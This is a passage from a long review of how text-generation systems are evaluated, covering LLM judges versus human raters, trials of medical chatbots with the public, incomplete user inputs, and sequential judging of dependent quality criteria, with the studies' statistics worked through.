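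A second large study, *Never Truly Out of Fashion* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek, 2026), used keyword searches of 24,291 text-generation papers from 1952 to 2025 to track how the criteria in human evaluations have changed. Among papers with a human evaluation, the share mentioning faithfulness, or whether a text stays true to its source, rose from 1.7% in 2015 to 29.8% in 2025. The researchers link this rise to growing interest in hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. Mentions of fluency and grammaticality are declining, perhaps because researchers now take both for granted.

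Reiter observed that more researchers now ask experts to mark specific errors, and mentions of this method did rise, from 3.7% of human evaluations in 2015 to 8.0% in 2025. Likert-type rating scales also rose over the same period, from 13.8% to 28.7%. Post-editing, in which people correct the output, fell from 28.6% at its peak around 2014 to 6.1% in 2025, although correcting a note is closer to a doctor's normal work than rating it from 1 to 5.

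### The rise of LLM judges

Yang and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of papers used LLM judges before 2023, but 46% did in 2025. The share using human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025, the first year in which LLM judges were more common than human evaluation. About 95% of papers used automatic metrics throughout this period.

Of the 679 papers that used an LLM judge, 254 (37.4%) compared its verdicts with people's. Another 246 reported no human evaluation. The remaining 179 used both people and an LLM judge but reported no comparison. In about three-quarters of these, people and the judge had rated at least one of the same criteria. Some of the teams that made no comparison may have relied on someone else's earlier test of the same judge.

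The paper's abstract gives a more alarming figure, that fewer than 8% of papers validated an LLM judge. This divides the 254 papers that did so by all 3,334, most of which had no LLM judge to validate. The 16% figure for 2025 has a similar problem, since only 46% of papers that year used an LLM judge. About a third of the papers that used one validated it.

The researchers measured how well LLM judges agree with people on each criterion using 70 papers that people had read, because the language model had missed many results. Converting the papers to plain text had destroyed most of the tables, so the model found about four results per paper where human readers found about 14. The typical correlation between LLM judges and people was moderately high for overall quality. For fluency and coherence, the median was around 0.4 or lower, with large differences between studies. At a correlation of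 0.4, one set of ratings accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other. Agreement on usefulness for a task was also poor.

A low correlation between an LLM judge and human raters can result from disagreement among the humans, which limits how well anything can match them. Suppose two doctors' ratings of coherence correlate at 0.4 because each rating combines the note's real coherence with that doctor's own unrelated errors. Even a judge that measured coherence perfectly would correlate with either doctor at only √0.4, or about 0.63. Averaging over more doctors would raise this limit, but most studies have few human raters.

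Agreement also depends on how much the texts vary in quality. If nearly all the notes are fluent, there is little variation to agree about. People and LLM judges may also have received different definitions of the same word. To show that an LLM judge is worse than a person, a study would have to compare the judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other, on the same texts and with the same instructions. The results also combine different tasks and judge models from papers up to 2025, so they provide little evidence about the newest models.

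### Is human evaluation declining?

Schmidtová and colleagues found no such decline. In their data, the share of papers with a human evaluation has stayed between 34% and 42% in every year since 2018, and a regression for 2015 to 2025 shows no trend. The two studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Yang and colleagues | Schmidtová and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers analysed | 3,334 | 24,291 |
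| Period | 2020–2025 | 1952–2025 |
| Venues | Four conferences | 215 at first, nine after 2022 |
| Method | Language models read the paper | Keyword search |
| Papers on translation | About 25% | More than half |
| Human evaluation | From 51% to 43% | 34% to 42% since 2018 |
| LLM-judge papers that also used people | 64% | 61% |

The mix of tasks explains part of the difference between the two studies' overall shares. In both, little more than a quarter of translation papers include human evaluation; researchers in that field have well-tested automatic metrics. If the share were 28% for translation and 45% for everything else, a collection that is half translation papers would show 36.5% overall, and one that is a quarter translation papers would show about 41%, even with the same evaluation practices.

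Keyword search also misses papers. On a test set of 51 papers, it found 82% of what human readers had found. It can produce false hits too, for example when a paper mentions human evaluation only in its discussion of earlier work. Both kinds of error make a real change over time harder to see.

The keywords probably missed even more of the LLM judges. For 2025, they found 224 papers with an LLM judge and more than 650 with a human evaluation. If human evaluations appear in 34% to 42% of papers, there were roughly 1,550 to 1,900 papers in total, and the keywords found LLM judges in 12% to 14% of them, compared with 46% in Yang's data. Translation researchers had barely begun to use LLM judges, but this cannot explain the whole gap. Even if no translation paper used one, and the other half of the papers used them at Yang's rate, the total would be about 23%. The search looked for a model's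 name followed by a word like "evaluates" or "rates", but papers can describe an LLM judge in many other ways.

The trends are easier to reconcile than the levels. The band from 34% to 42% is eight points wide, as large as the whole drop in Yang's data, and a fall in the last year alone would barely affect a regression over eleven years. Yang's drop came late in the period. The share of papers with a human evaluation was 51% in 2020 and 43% in 2025, but it was also 51% over all six years (1,711 of 3,334 papers), so it must have been above 51% in at least one year between.

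The change of venues may also hide a decline in the keyword data. The earlier years include workshops and small conferences, while the years after 2022 come from nine major venues. Schmidtová and colleagues note that workshop papers report human evaluation less often, so the recent figures may be too high compared with the earlier ones.

The share of papers with a human evaluation most likely held steady for years and then fell at the main conferences in 2025, though one year is weak evidence of a lasting decline. The number of such papers has grown because the field publishes more papers. By the keyword count, it rose from around 550 a year in 2018 and 2019 to more than 650 in 2025.

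### Do LLM judges replace people?

Yang and colleagues found that papers with an LLM judge were 1.28 times as likely to include a human evaluation as papers without one (95% interval 1.16 to 1.41). Their regression held the year, conference and main tasks constant. If 45% of otherwise similar papers without an LLM judge had a human evaluation, about 58% of those with one would. If LLM judges simply replaced people, we would expect fewer human evaluations in the papers that use them.

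The same regression gives a ratio of 0.86 for 2025 compared with 2020, so the fall in 2025 remains after adjusting for the papers' tasks. The interval runs from 0.74 to 1.00, so the result is borderline. Translation and question answering had much larger effects, and papers on these tasks used human evaluation about half as often as other papers.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the growing use of LLM judges does not mean that these are replacing human evaluation, though they also describe a possible substitution effect in dialogue, summarisation and question answering. The ratio rules out the simplest form of substitution, in which a team uses either people or an LLM judge, but LLM judges could still have reduced human evaluation overall if the teams that adopted them were already more thorough.

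Suppose half of all teams are thorough and include a human evaluation in 80% of their papers, while the other half are hasty and do so in 20%. All the thorough teams then start using LLM judges, and some decide they no longer need people, so the rate among thorough teams falls to 60%. The hasty teams change nothing. The overall share of papers with a human evaluation drops from 50% to 40%, entirely because of LLM judges. Yet papers with an LLM judge are now three times as likely to include a human evaluation as papers without one, 60% against 20%. A regression could correct for this only if it included a measure of how thorough each team is, and this one did not.

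Researchers now also recruit people to check LLM judges. In 254 of the 433 papers that used both human evaluation and LLM judges, the researchers compared the two, and some of these human evaluations may exist only for that purpose. These statistics count a paper in which three people check 50 of an LLM judge's verdicts the same as one in which 60 readers compare the systems themselves. The numbers of annotators and rated items would help to tell such papers apart, but Schmidtová and colleagues could not extract them reliably and left them out.

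## Does it matter that evaluators do not check the inputs?

Bojic and colleagues found no paper in which people evaluated a system's inputs. Researchers do often look at inputs, but usually to judge the output or clean up a test set. Neither practice shows how well real users describe what they need, or what a system does when they describe it badly.

### What it means to check an input

Judges often rate an output against its input. For example, a doctor may check whether the transcript supports a consultation note, then score the note. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), three language models answered 30 posts from a forum where people ask doctors medical questions. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated the answers with the original post beside them. The physicians scored accuracy, completeness and possible harm, among other criteria, all of which depend on what the patient wrote.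 The criteria did not include the quality of the post, such as whether it gave enough detail for a safe answer.

Researchers often have evaluators judge outputs against the input, as the frequent use of criteria such as relevance to the input and faithfulness shows. Reiter observes that language models now almost always write fluently, so researchers focus more on accuracy and omissions, which evaluators usually assess against the input.

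Researchers also check test sets for errors before testing any system on them. They might remove a question with no right answer, or rewrite a medical case that two doctors read differently. This is a normal part of building a test set, and several of the studies below did it carefully.

A test set without errors still doesn't show what users leave out. To learn that, someone has to read and rate what real users typed, for example by recording whether a patient's messages to a medical chatbot mention the symptoms a doctor would need to know. Bojic and colleagues write that earlier evaluations assumed the inputs were good, and they propose that one group of people use the system and another group then judge both the questions and the answers.

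### How unrated inputs can mislead

Suppose two clinics each test a different program for writing consultation notes, and doctors judge whether each note is acceptable. Some transcripts are complete and others have minutes missing:

| | Acceptable notes from complete transcripts | Acceptable notes from incomplete transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Program A | 90% | 40% |
| Program B | 80% | 30% |

Program A is better on both kinds of transcript. But its clinic has poor microphones, so 70% of its transcripts are incomplete, compared with 10% at Program B's clinic. Program A produces acceptable notes 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 40% = 55% of the time, compared with 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75% for Program B. Anyone who saw only these totals would buy the worse program. If the doctors had also marked each transcript as complete or incomplete, the mistake would be obvious.

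Researchers can avoid this problem by giving both programs the same transcripts, as most laboratory comparisons do. But this doesn't help if the shared transcripts are all good. Suppose Program C produces acceptable notes from 95% of complete transcripts but only 20% of incomplete ones. Program D does so for 90% and 70%, because it flags the missing minutes and prompts the doctor to fill them in. On a test set of complete transcripts, Program C scores higher, 95% to 90%. In a clinic where 40% of transcripts are incomplete, Program C produces acceptable notes 65% of the time and Program D 82%.

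Zeng and Nie took a risk of this kind when they left out discussions that were hard to understand. Bojic and colleagues defend the filtering, arguing that it brought the data closer to everyday dialogue. Their defense is reasonable if users rarely write messages that are hard to understand.

In the sleep-coaching trial by Bojic and colleagues, good questions received good answers somewhat more often than bad questions did, but larger studies with members of the public provide stronger evidence on how much real inputs affect real results.

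### A trial of medical chatbots with the public

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine having a medical problem at home. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups could consult a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) through a chat window. The control group could use whatever they normally would, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

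Each participant worked through one or two of ten written scenarios, and the researchers collected 600 responses per group. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly develops a severe headache during an evening at the cinema. The text also described the person's daily life and medical history, including irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what was worth mentioning.

They then said which service they needed, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and which medical conditions they considered relevant. Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right service for each, and four others had independently listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. A participant's answer on conditions counted as correct if it included at least one from that list.

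The researchers also gave the full scenarios and the same questions directly to the models. On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right service in 56.3%. People using those models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right service in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group chose the right service about as often as the chatbot users did, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). At that ratio, if a third of chatbot users named one, a little under half of the control group did.

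### Where the correct answers went missing

Poor inputs are only one possible reason why people did so much worse than the models alone. Bean and colleagues therefore searched the conversations to see how often the model had named a relevant condition at any point:

| | Model alone | Model, during the conversation | User's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
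| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

The share falls by about 26 percentage points between the first two columns, averaged over the three models. It then falls by at least 31 more points for every model between the conversation and the user's answer. So in at least 31% of conversations, the model named a relevant condition and the user left it out. Missing information doesn't directly explain this larger drop, because the model had already made a correct suggestion.

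Users may have ignored good suggestions because they could not tell which ones were good. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Users listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. A vague message could make the good suggestions harder to identify if it led the model to offer a longer and less accurate list.

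The researchers rated real users' inputs in 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. They recorded whether the user's first message contained enough information to identify the condition, and whether the user had supplied enough by the end. In 16 transcripts, the first message gave only partial information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked and sometimes unprompted. The other nine users added nothing. For example, one person whose scenario described gallstones never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

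The models also made errors in the same transcripts. In two cases, a model gave a correct answer first, then added wrong ones as the user supplied more details. In two others, a model focused its response on one minor phrase in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

For some failures, it is harder to tell whether the input or the model was at fault. Bean and colleagues describe two users who sent GPT-4o very similar messages about a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One user got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other got advice to seek emergency care. Both had mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one had written that the headache came on suddenly, a classic warning sign of this kind of bleed, so the inputs differed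 in a medically important way. Even so, the symptoms both users reported are alarming enough that lying down in a dark room was bad advice.

The 26-point fall is best read as an upper limit on the damage done by incomplete messages, because it also includes the models' misreadings and may partly result from how people phrased their requests. The researchers had directly asked the models to name the relevant conditions, while several users asked narrow questions, such as whether their symptoms could be due to stress. A model can answer that question properly without naming anything on the doctors' list.

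The participants were also pretending to have symptoms they had only read about, and they had no reason to be frightened. Real patients might describe their pain more fully, or they might be too ill to type much.

### Would cheaper tests have revealed the problem?

Developers usually test a model's medical knowledge with exam questions. Bean and colleagues tested models on 236 questions about the same conditions as their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions. The models typically scored above the pass mark of about 60%, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people using the same model did on the matching scenario. In several cases, a model scored more than 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users gave a correct answer.

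Experts write exam questions as complete inputs, so these questions can't show what happens when a patient leaves something out. Simulated users may not be a good substitute for people either. When the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient in 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did.

Simulations could still be useful if they showed which scenarios people would find difficult. To test this, the researchers fitted a line relating people's accuracy on each scenario to that of the simulated patients. A slope of 1 would mean that a scenario ten points harder for the simulated patients was also ten points harder for people. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing a service. For naming conditions, they were between −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulation had no predictive value. All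 of these estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model. The simulated patients also varied much less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right service or none did.

### Have newer models solved the problem?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and newer models have since replaced all three they tested. No published study appears to have repeated the trial with current models. The researchers expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but did not know whether people would get better results with them. Much of the testing since then cannot answer that question because it does not involve people using the models. For example, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested GPT-5.5 and two other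 models by giving them respiratory questions directly. GPT-5.5 did best, though all three sometimes recommended less urgent care than the case required.

Studies of how models respond to a vague opening message are more relevant. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) wrote four cases in which a patient begins with a few misspelled words and reveals the danger over later messages. In July 2026 they ran these scripts on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 9 of the 12 combinations of case and model, the first reply included home-care advice.

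One of these patients writes about throwing up and suspects food poisoning. Later messages reveal that the patient has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection, which together with the symptoms suggests a life-threatening complication. All three models responded to the opening message with home-care advice and a list of warning signs, without questions about chronic illness or regular medication. When a patient opened with "chest hurt", all three began with emergency warnings and questions. The models were most likely to give advice too early when the message sounded harmless.

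Hua and colleagues then instructed the models to ask a few important questions before giving advice. The number of first replies with premature advice fell from nine to zero, which mostly shows that the models follow instructions. They still did not always ask the right questions, and only one of the three models now asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication. The study is also small, with one run per combination and scripted patients, and the researchers note that some early advice can be perfectly safe.

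Two other tests suggest that weak interviewing persists in recent systems. In the simulated consultations of *AIPatient Arena* (2026), incomplete history-taking was common across model families, and most models' main omission was the patient's past medical history. Hua and colleagues also cite Ramaswamy and colleagues' 2026 evaluation of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service. In borderline cases, the service's advice on how urgently to seek care shifted when family or friends had played down the symptoms (odds ratio 11.7, 95% interval 3.7 to 36.6), mostly towards less urgent care.

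In the largest experiment with real users, a chatbot suggested more accurate diagnoses when it asked follow-up questions. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, randomly assigned 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app who had symptoms of their own to five versions of a research chatbot. The baseline left users to decide what to say, as ordinary chatbots do, while the other four asked follow-up questions to draw out more information. The researchers measured accuracy by whether the chatbot's five suggested diagnoses included the one a health professional had given the user. The four interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate than the baseline, and each was also more accurate when compared with it separately.

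All five versions used the same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which has since been superseded. Because the researchers also assigned the versions at random, the difference must come from how each version conducted the conversation. The study has two weaknesses. Only 1,228 people, about 9%, reported a diagnosis, and some may have reported it wrongly. The researchers also scored the chatbot's suggestions without measuring whether users understood or acted on them, and Bean and colleagues found the larger loss at that stage.

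Users do not seem to mind a chatbot's extra questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people with health questions of their own rated a chatbot that asked for context as more helpful and more efficient than the model it was built on.

### Incomplete instructions outside medicine

Users other than patients also leave things out. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested what happens when a user gives the details of a task gradually. They took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summarisation, and split each into small pieces. In one arithmetic problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour while two melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to work out how long he needs to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long the boy will take to get ready for a snowball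 fight, then gives the production rate, the target and the melting rate in later messages.

A model that answers before it receives the detail about melting will give three hours instead of the correct five, and may then keep relying on that first attempt. Across 15 models, performance was on average 39% lower when the details arrived piece by piece than when the model received the original instruction at once. Performance fell about as much for the best models at the time as for the weakest.

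Splitting an instruction also changes its wording, so Laban and colleagues also tested giving the models all the pieces at once as a list. Performance was then 95.1% of the original, so rewording alone did little harm. Three of the smaller models were more sensitive to wording and kept only about 86% to 92% of their original performance.

For GPT-4o, on four of the tasks, the researchers also tried repeating the information:

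| How GPT-4o received the information | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original instruction | 93.0 |
| All pieces at once, as a list | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, each time repeating the earlier ones | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then all of them again at the end | 76.6 |

In the last version, the final message contained everything the model needed, but the score was 14 points lower than when the model saw the same list at the start. The model's earlier attempts had evidently made its final answer worse. A person who rated these conversations only on whether the user had supplied enough information would give them all full marks and miss the problem, so a useful rating also has to record when the information arrived.

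The users in this experiment were simulated. Laban and colleagues argue that real conversations would probably go worse, since their simulated user always supplied every detail in the end. However, the results of Bean and colleagues are a reason for caution about predictions based on simulated users. The models tested are from 2025 or earlier. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, report that even the strongest models still show the effect. But they also trained several small models to reach 92% to 100% of their single-message performance, so the effect is not fixed.

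Another remedy is to repair the input. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the failures to a mismatch between what users express and what models infer. An intermediary between user and model, which rewrote the user's messages to make the goal clearer, recovered much of the lost performance. If the same model does better with clearer input, the original input was part of the cause.

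A user may also never supply the missing detail. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks and left some of them out of the prompt. Models often guessed what was missing, but inconsistently, and their guesses were more likely to get worse when the developer updated the model. A more detailed input is not always better, though. Writing every requirement into one long prompt also hurt performance, because the models struggled to follow so many instructions.

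Evaluators who check only the outputs can miss an ambiguous request, even if they compare several answers from the same model. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested this by having models write ten programs for each of a set of short programming tasks with details missing. The programs did become less consistent on average, by a factor of 2.79. But for between 50.3% and 73.0% of the incomplete tasks, depending on the model and the test set, all ten programs behaved identically because the model had interpreted the task the same way each time. In these cases the outputs don't show that the request was unclear, so an evaluator has to examine the request itself.

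### Shouldn't a good system cope with poor inputs?

Patients will never describe their symptoms as completely as an exam question does. A medical chatbot that needs complete descriptions is therefore a poor one, and marking down the patient's message can look like an excuse for it. Doctors are not excused in this way, because finding out what the patient has not mentioned is an important part of their job. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study of 80 new patients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis that doctors reached from only the referral letter and the patient's account agreed with the final one.

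The system should bear the responsibility, as the objection says, but evaluators can tell whether it copes with poor inputs only if they know which inputs were poor. Suppose half of patients send complete descriptions, and two chatbots each give a correct answer to 60% of all patients. The first is right for 90% of the complete descriptions and 30% of the incomplete ones, and the second for 65% and 55%. Although their totals are the same, the developers of the first should teach it to ask more questions, while those of the second should improve its medical knowledge.

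Breda and colleagues did have inputs rated in this way, by clinicians who read 517 of the conversations and judged whether each contained enough information for an accurate diagnosis. The chatbot's suggestions were more accurate overall than the diagnoses other clinicians had written from the same transcripts, and this was also true of the conversations rated best. The chatbot did better than these other clinicians where they were unsure of their diagnoses, and about as well where they were confident. This suggests that the chatbot performs fairly well with limited information, although the clinicians could not ask questions, as they would in a consultation.

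Some decisions don't require rating the inputs. A health service that wants to know whether a chatbot helps its patients can try it on a representative sample of them, and the average result will already reflect how well or badly they describe their symptoms. Bean and colleagues needed no input ratings for their main finding, and read the transcripts afterwards to explain it. Evaluators need ratings to learn why a system fails, or how it would perform for people who communicate differently from those in the test. Ratings matter less for a task such as translating published news articles, where the text already exists and its readers can't add to it.

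In a conversation, the system also influences the quality of its own inputs, because what users write after their first message depends partly on what the system asks. A single rating of the inputs across the whole conversation would credit users with information that the system's questions drew out. Bean and colleagues avoided this by rating the first message and the whole exchange separately. The difference between the two ratings shows how much the conversation added.

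Input ratings can be biased too. To a rater who knows that the patient turned out to have diabetes, its absence from the first message will seem an obvious omission, and a rater who has just read a wrong answer may too readily blame the question. Evaluators could reduce this bias by having people rate the inputs before they see the outputs or the correct answer. They should also keep the poor inputs in the results and report them separately, because discarding them would produce another artificially clean test set.

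The number of transcripts evaluators need to read depends on their purpose. In the trial, 16 of 30 first messages were partial, which gives a Wilson interval of about 36% to 70% for the true share. That is enough to show that partial messages were common in the trial. But suppose evaluators want to compare two chatbots, one that ends 50% of its conversations with information missing and one that ends 40% that way. They would need nearly 400 conversations with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

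## Should quality criteria be judged separately when they depend on each other?

Bojic and colleagues found no paper among their 173 in which one quality criterion depended on another, and they consider this a gap. How serious the gap is depends on why the criteria are related. Scores for fluency and accuracy can rise and fall together because an output cannot have one without the other, because the same programs tend to do well on both, or because judges don't distinguish between them.

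### Why scores on different criteria move together

Some criteria logically depend on others. A consultation note that reads "Allergy she the not rash was" makes no statement that could be accurate, so a judge who has to rate its accuracy must make up an answer. *A Human Evaluation of AMR-to-English Generation Systems* (2020) describes this problem in sentences that programs generated from diagrams of their meaning. People rated each sentence for fluency and for adequacy, or how well it conveyed the meaning, and an incomprehensible sentence necessarily scored low on both. Even so, the correlation between the two ratings was only 0.68 in a pilot and 0.58 in the main survey. The researchers suggest that the correlation fell because they had improved the instructions or because the main survey contained fewer very bad sentences. The second explanation makes sense, because this dependence matters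 only when an output is too garbled to understand.

Criteria can also be correlated without any logical connection. A program that receives bad audio may write notes that are both clumsy and wrong, although a clumsy note can be right. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) found that most pairs of criteria had correlations below 0.5 in human ratings from six tasks. The highest correlation, 0.76, was between how interesting and how enjoyable a dialogue was. Researchers could rate one criterion and skip the rest if all the correlations were close to 1, but at 0.4 they would lose most of the information.

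The correlation between two criteria can change sign depending on which texts researchers compare. *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* (2024) found that human ratings of accuracy and fluency were positively correlated across a whole collection of translations, but negatively correlated among translations of the same passage. Notes on consultations may follow the same pattern. Notes may be both fluent and accurate when the consultation is short and routine, and neither when it is long and confused. But among several notes on the same consultation, the one that includes every detail may be the most accurate and the hardest to read.

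A halo effect occurs when a judge's opinion of one criterion affects their opinion of another. A doctor who dislikes a note's clumsy prose may start to doubt statements that are true. The psychologist Edward Thorndike documented the effect in 1920 in people's ratings of other people. Halo effects also produce correlated scores, so researchers cannot tell from a correlation alone whether it comes from the texts or the judges. To find out, they have to change one property of a text, leave the others alone, and see which scores change.

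### Judging criteria in sequence

When one criterion logically depends on another, sequential evaluation skips questions that have no sensible answer. Bojic and colleagues give an item a composite score of "good" if it passes every criterion and "bad" as soon as it fails one. They expect early stopping to save evaluators time, but left testing this to later work.

We can calculate how many judgements it should save. Let p₁ be the probability that an item passes the first criterion, p₂ the probability that it passes the second given that it passed the first, and so on. Every item receives the first judgement, a share p₁ receives the second, and a share p₁p₂ receives the third. The expected number of judgements per item is therefore

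1 + p₁ + p₁p₂ + …

with one term for each criterion. The share of items that pass everything is the product of all the probabilities.

For example, doctors might judge 100 notes from each of two programs on whether they are readable, accurate and complete:

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | 80 | 80 |
| Accurate | 80 | 80 |
| Complete | 80 | 80 |
| Average | 80 | 80 |
| Pass all three | 80 | 40 |

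Suppose two programs each write 100 clinical notes, and 80% of each program's notes pass each of three criteria: readability, accuracy and completeness. Program A's failures are all in the same 20 notes, so the other 80 pass all three criteria. Program B's failures are in 60 different notes, with one fault each, so only 40 pass all three. A clinic that wants notes its doctors can sign without changes should choose Program A, but the pass rates for each criterion are identical. When 80% of notes pass each criterion, the share that passes all three can be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

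In a sequential evaluation, Program A's notes pass the three steps with probabilities 0.8, 1 and 1, so doctors make 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6 judgements per note instead of three. Program B's probabilities are 0.8, 0.75 and 0.67, which gives 2.4 judgements per note. The saving shrinks as systems improve. If 98% of the notes that reach each step pass it, doctors make 2.94 judgements per note.

The order that needs the fewest judgements isn't always the fastest. Suppose 90% of notes are readable and 60% are accurate, independently of each other. It takes ten seconds to judge whether a note is readable and two minutes to check it against the transcript. Starting with accuracy takes an average of 1.6 judgements and 126 seconds per note, while starting with readability takes 1.9 judgements but only 118 seconds.

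Researchers can also calculate the composite score without judging in sequence or stopping early. If doctors answer all three questions about every note, anyone can count the notes that passed all three, as long as the researchers keep the verdicts for each note instead of publishing only three averages.

### Two earlier sequential designs

Researchers were already using sequential designs before the 2023 review. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) used one in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* to test Meena, a Google chatbot that could talk about any subject. They gave several chatbots the same 1,477 short conversations to continue, and five crowdworkers judged each reply.

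The workers first decided whether the reply made sense in context. They had to answer no if anything seemed off, including a factual error. If it made sense, they then decided whether it was specific to the conversation. When someone says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" makes sense but would fit dozens of other conversations, while a reply about Roger Federer would count as specific. A reply that did not make sense automatically counted as not specific.

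The researchers added the second question because evasive chatbots do well on the first. To demonstrate this, they built one that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". They compared it with DialoGPT, a genuine chatbot:

| | Sensible | Specific | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasive chatbot | 70% | 0% | 35% |
| DialoGPT | 62% | 39% | 51% |

Their overall score is the average in the last column, which gives half credit to a reply that is sensible but generic. Under the strict rule that Bojic and colleagues propose, such a reply would fail, and the scores would be 0% and 39%. Two older chatbots, Mitsuku and Cleverbot, had the same average, but Mitsuku's replies were more often sensible and Cleverbot's more often specific. Since only sensible replies could count as specific, Cleverbot would rank higher under the strict rule.

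The second design tests whether a source document supports what a system writes. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) describes a protocol called Attributable to Identified Sources. Judges first see the output and any earlier conversation, but not the source, and decide whether they can understand all the information in the output. If a consultation note said only "She is allergic to it", they would answer no, because nothing identifies "it". Judges who could see the source transcript might fill in "penicillin" without noticing the fault. The researchers found that hiding the source was crucial for getting strict answers.

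Judges who understand the output then see the source and decide whether it supports everything in the output. They check whether they could truthfully put "according to the source" in front of the output. The output fails if even one detail is unsupported. Five judges assess each item, and the majority decides.

Rashkin and colleagues report the second result as a share of the outputs that passed the first step, so it corresponds to p₂ in the formula. They tested two versions of T5, a Google language model, on 200 questions from conversations:

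| | Understandable | Supported, if understandable | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on the task | 43.0% | 82.6% | 36% |
| After training on the task | 99.0% | 87.9% | 87% |

In the middle column, the two versions seem about equally good, and the difference is not statistically significant. But the trained version gave an understandable and supported answer more than twice as often. Anyone who quotes a result from a later step should also quote the results from the earlier steps.

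Both papers were still preprints when the reviewers searched in April 2023, and the review excluded preprints. However, Rashkin and colleagues also describe a 2020 study by Durmus, He and Diab, whose judges checked whether a summary sentence was understandable and only then whether it was faithful to the source. That study appeared at ACL, so the review's five venues had published at least one other case of dependent criteria besides the image-caption guidelines.

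### Do human judges keep criteria apart?

Sequential evaluation does not prevent halo effects, because a judge has already formed an impression of the text before reaching the accuracy question. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how strongly such impressions affect crowdworkers. In one experiment, the workers checked pairs of answers for several kinds of error, and in some pairs one answer was a response to a different request.

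The workers correctly marked down answers to the wrong request as irrelevant. But they also reported more false statements and contradictions in these answers, which should be no more likely to contain either. The instructions had told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people quickly decide an answer is bad and then expect to find errors in it. However, the workers did not report more repetition or formatting errors in these answers.

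In a second experiment, the researchers secretly instructed language models to answer either cautiously or assertively. They then compared the crowdworkers' verdicts with their own more careful checks of 300 answers:

| Style of answer | Factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
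| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers thought the assertive answers were the most accurate, while the researchers found them the least accurate. The researchers' figures are imprecise because they divided their 300 checks among five styles. They were also not neutral judges of their own hypothesis, and the cautious answers were shorter, so they contained fewer statements that could be wrong. But these weaknesses do not explain why crowdworkers missed so many errors in the assertive answers. Adding a separate question about accuracy does not help much if confident wording determines how crowdworkers respond to it.

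Experimenters can reduce some of this confusion by controlling what judges see. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017) reported a correlation of 0.81 between ratings of naturalness and of overall quality. The organisers of a later competition, described in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019), collected the two ratings separately to reduce this correlation. They also hid the input data from the people rating naturalness, who therefore couldn't penalise a sentence for leaving something out. A lower correlation doesn't prove that the ratings are better, though, because some of the original correlation may have reflected a real link between naturalness and overall quality.

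### Do LLM judges keep criteria apart?

In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) damaged each of 1,000 texts in 18 ways, such as adding spelling mistakes or deleting a sentence. They meant each change to affect only certain criteria, and 40 people checked a sample to confirm which. They then asked LLM judges to score the original and damaged texts.

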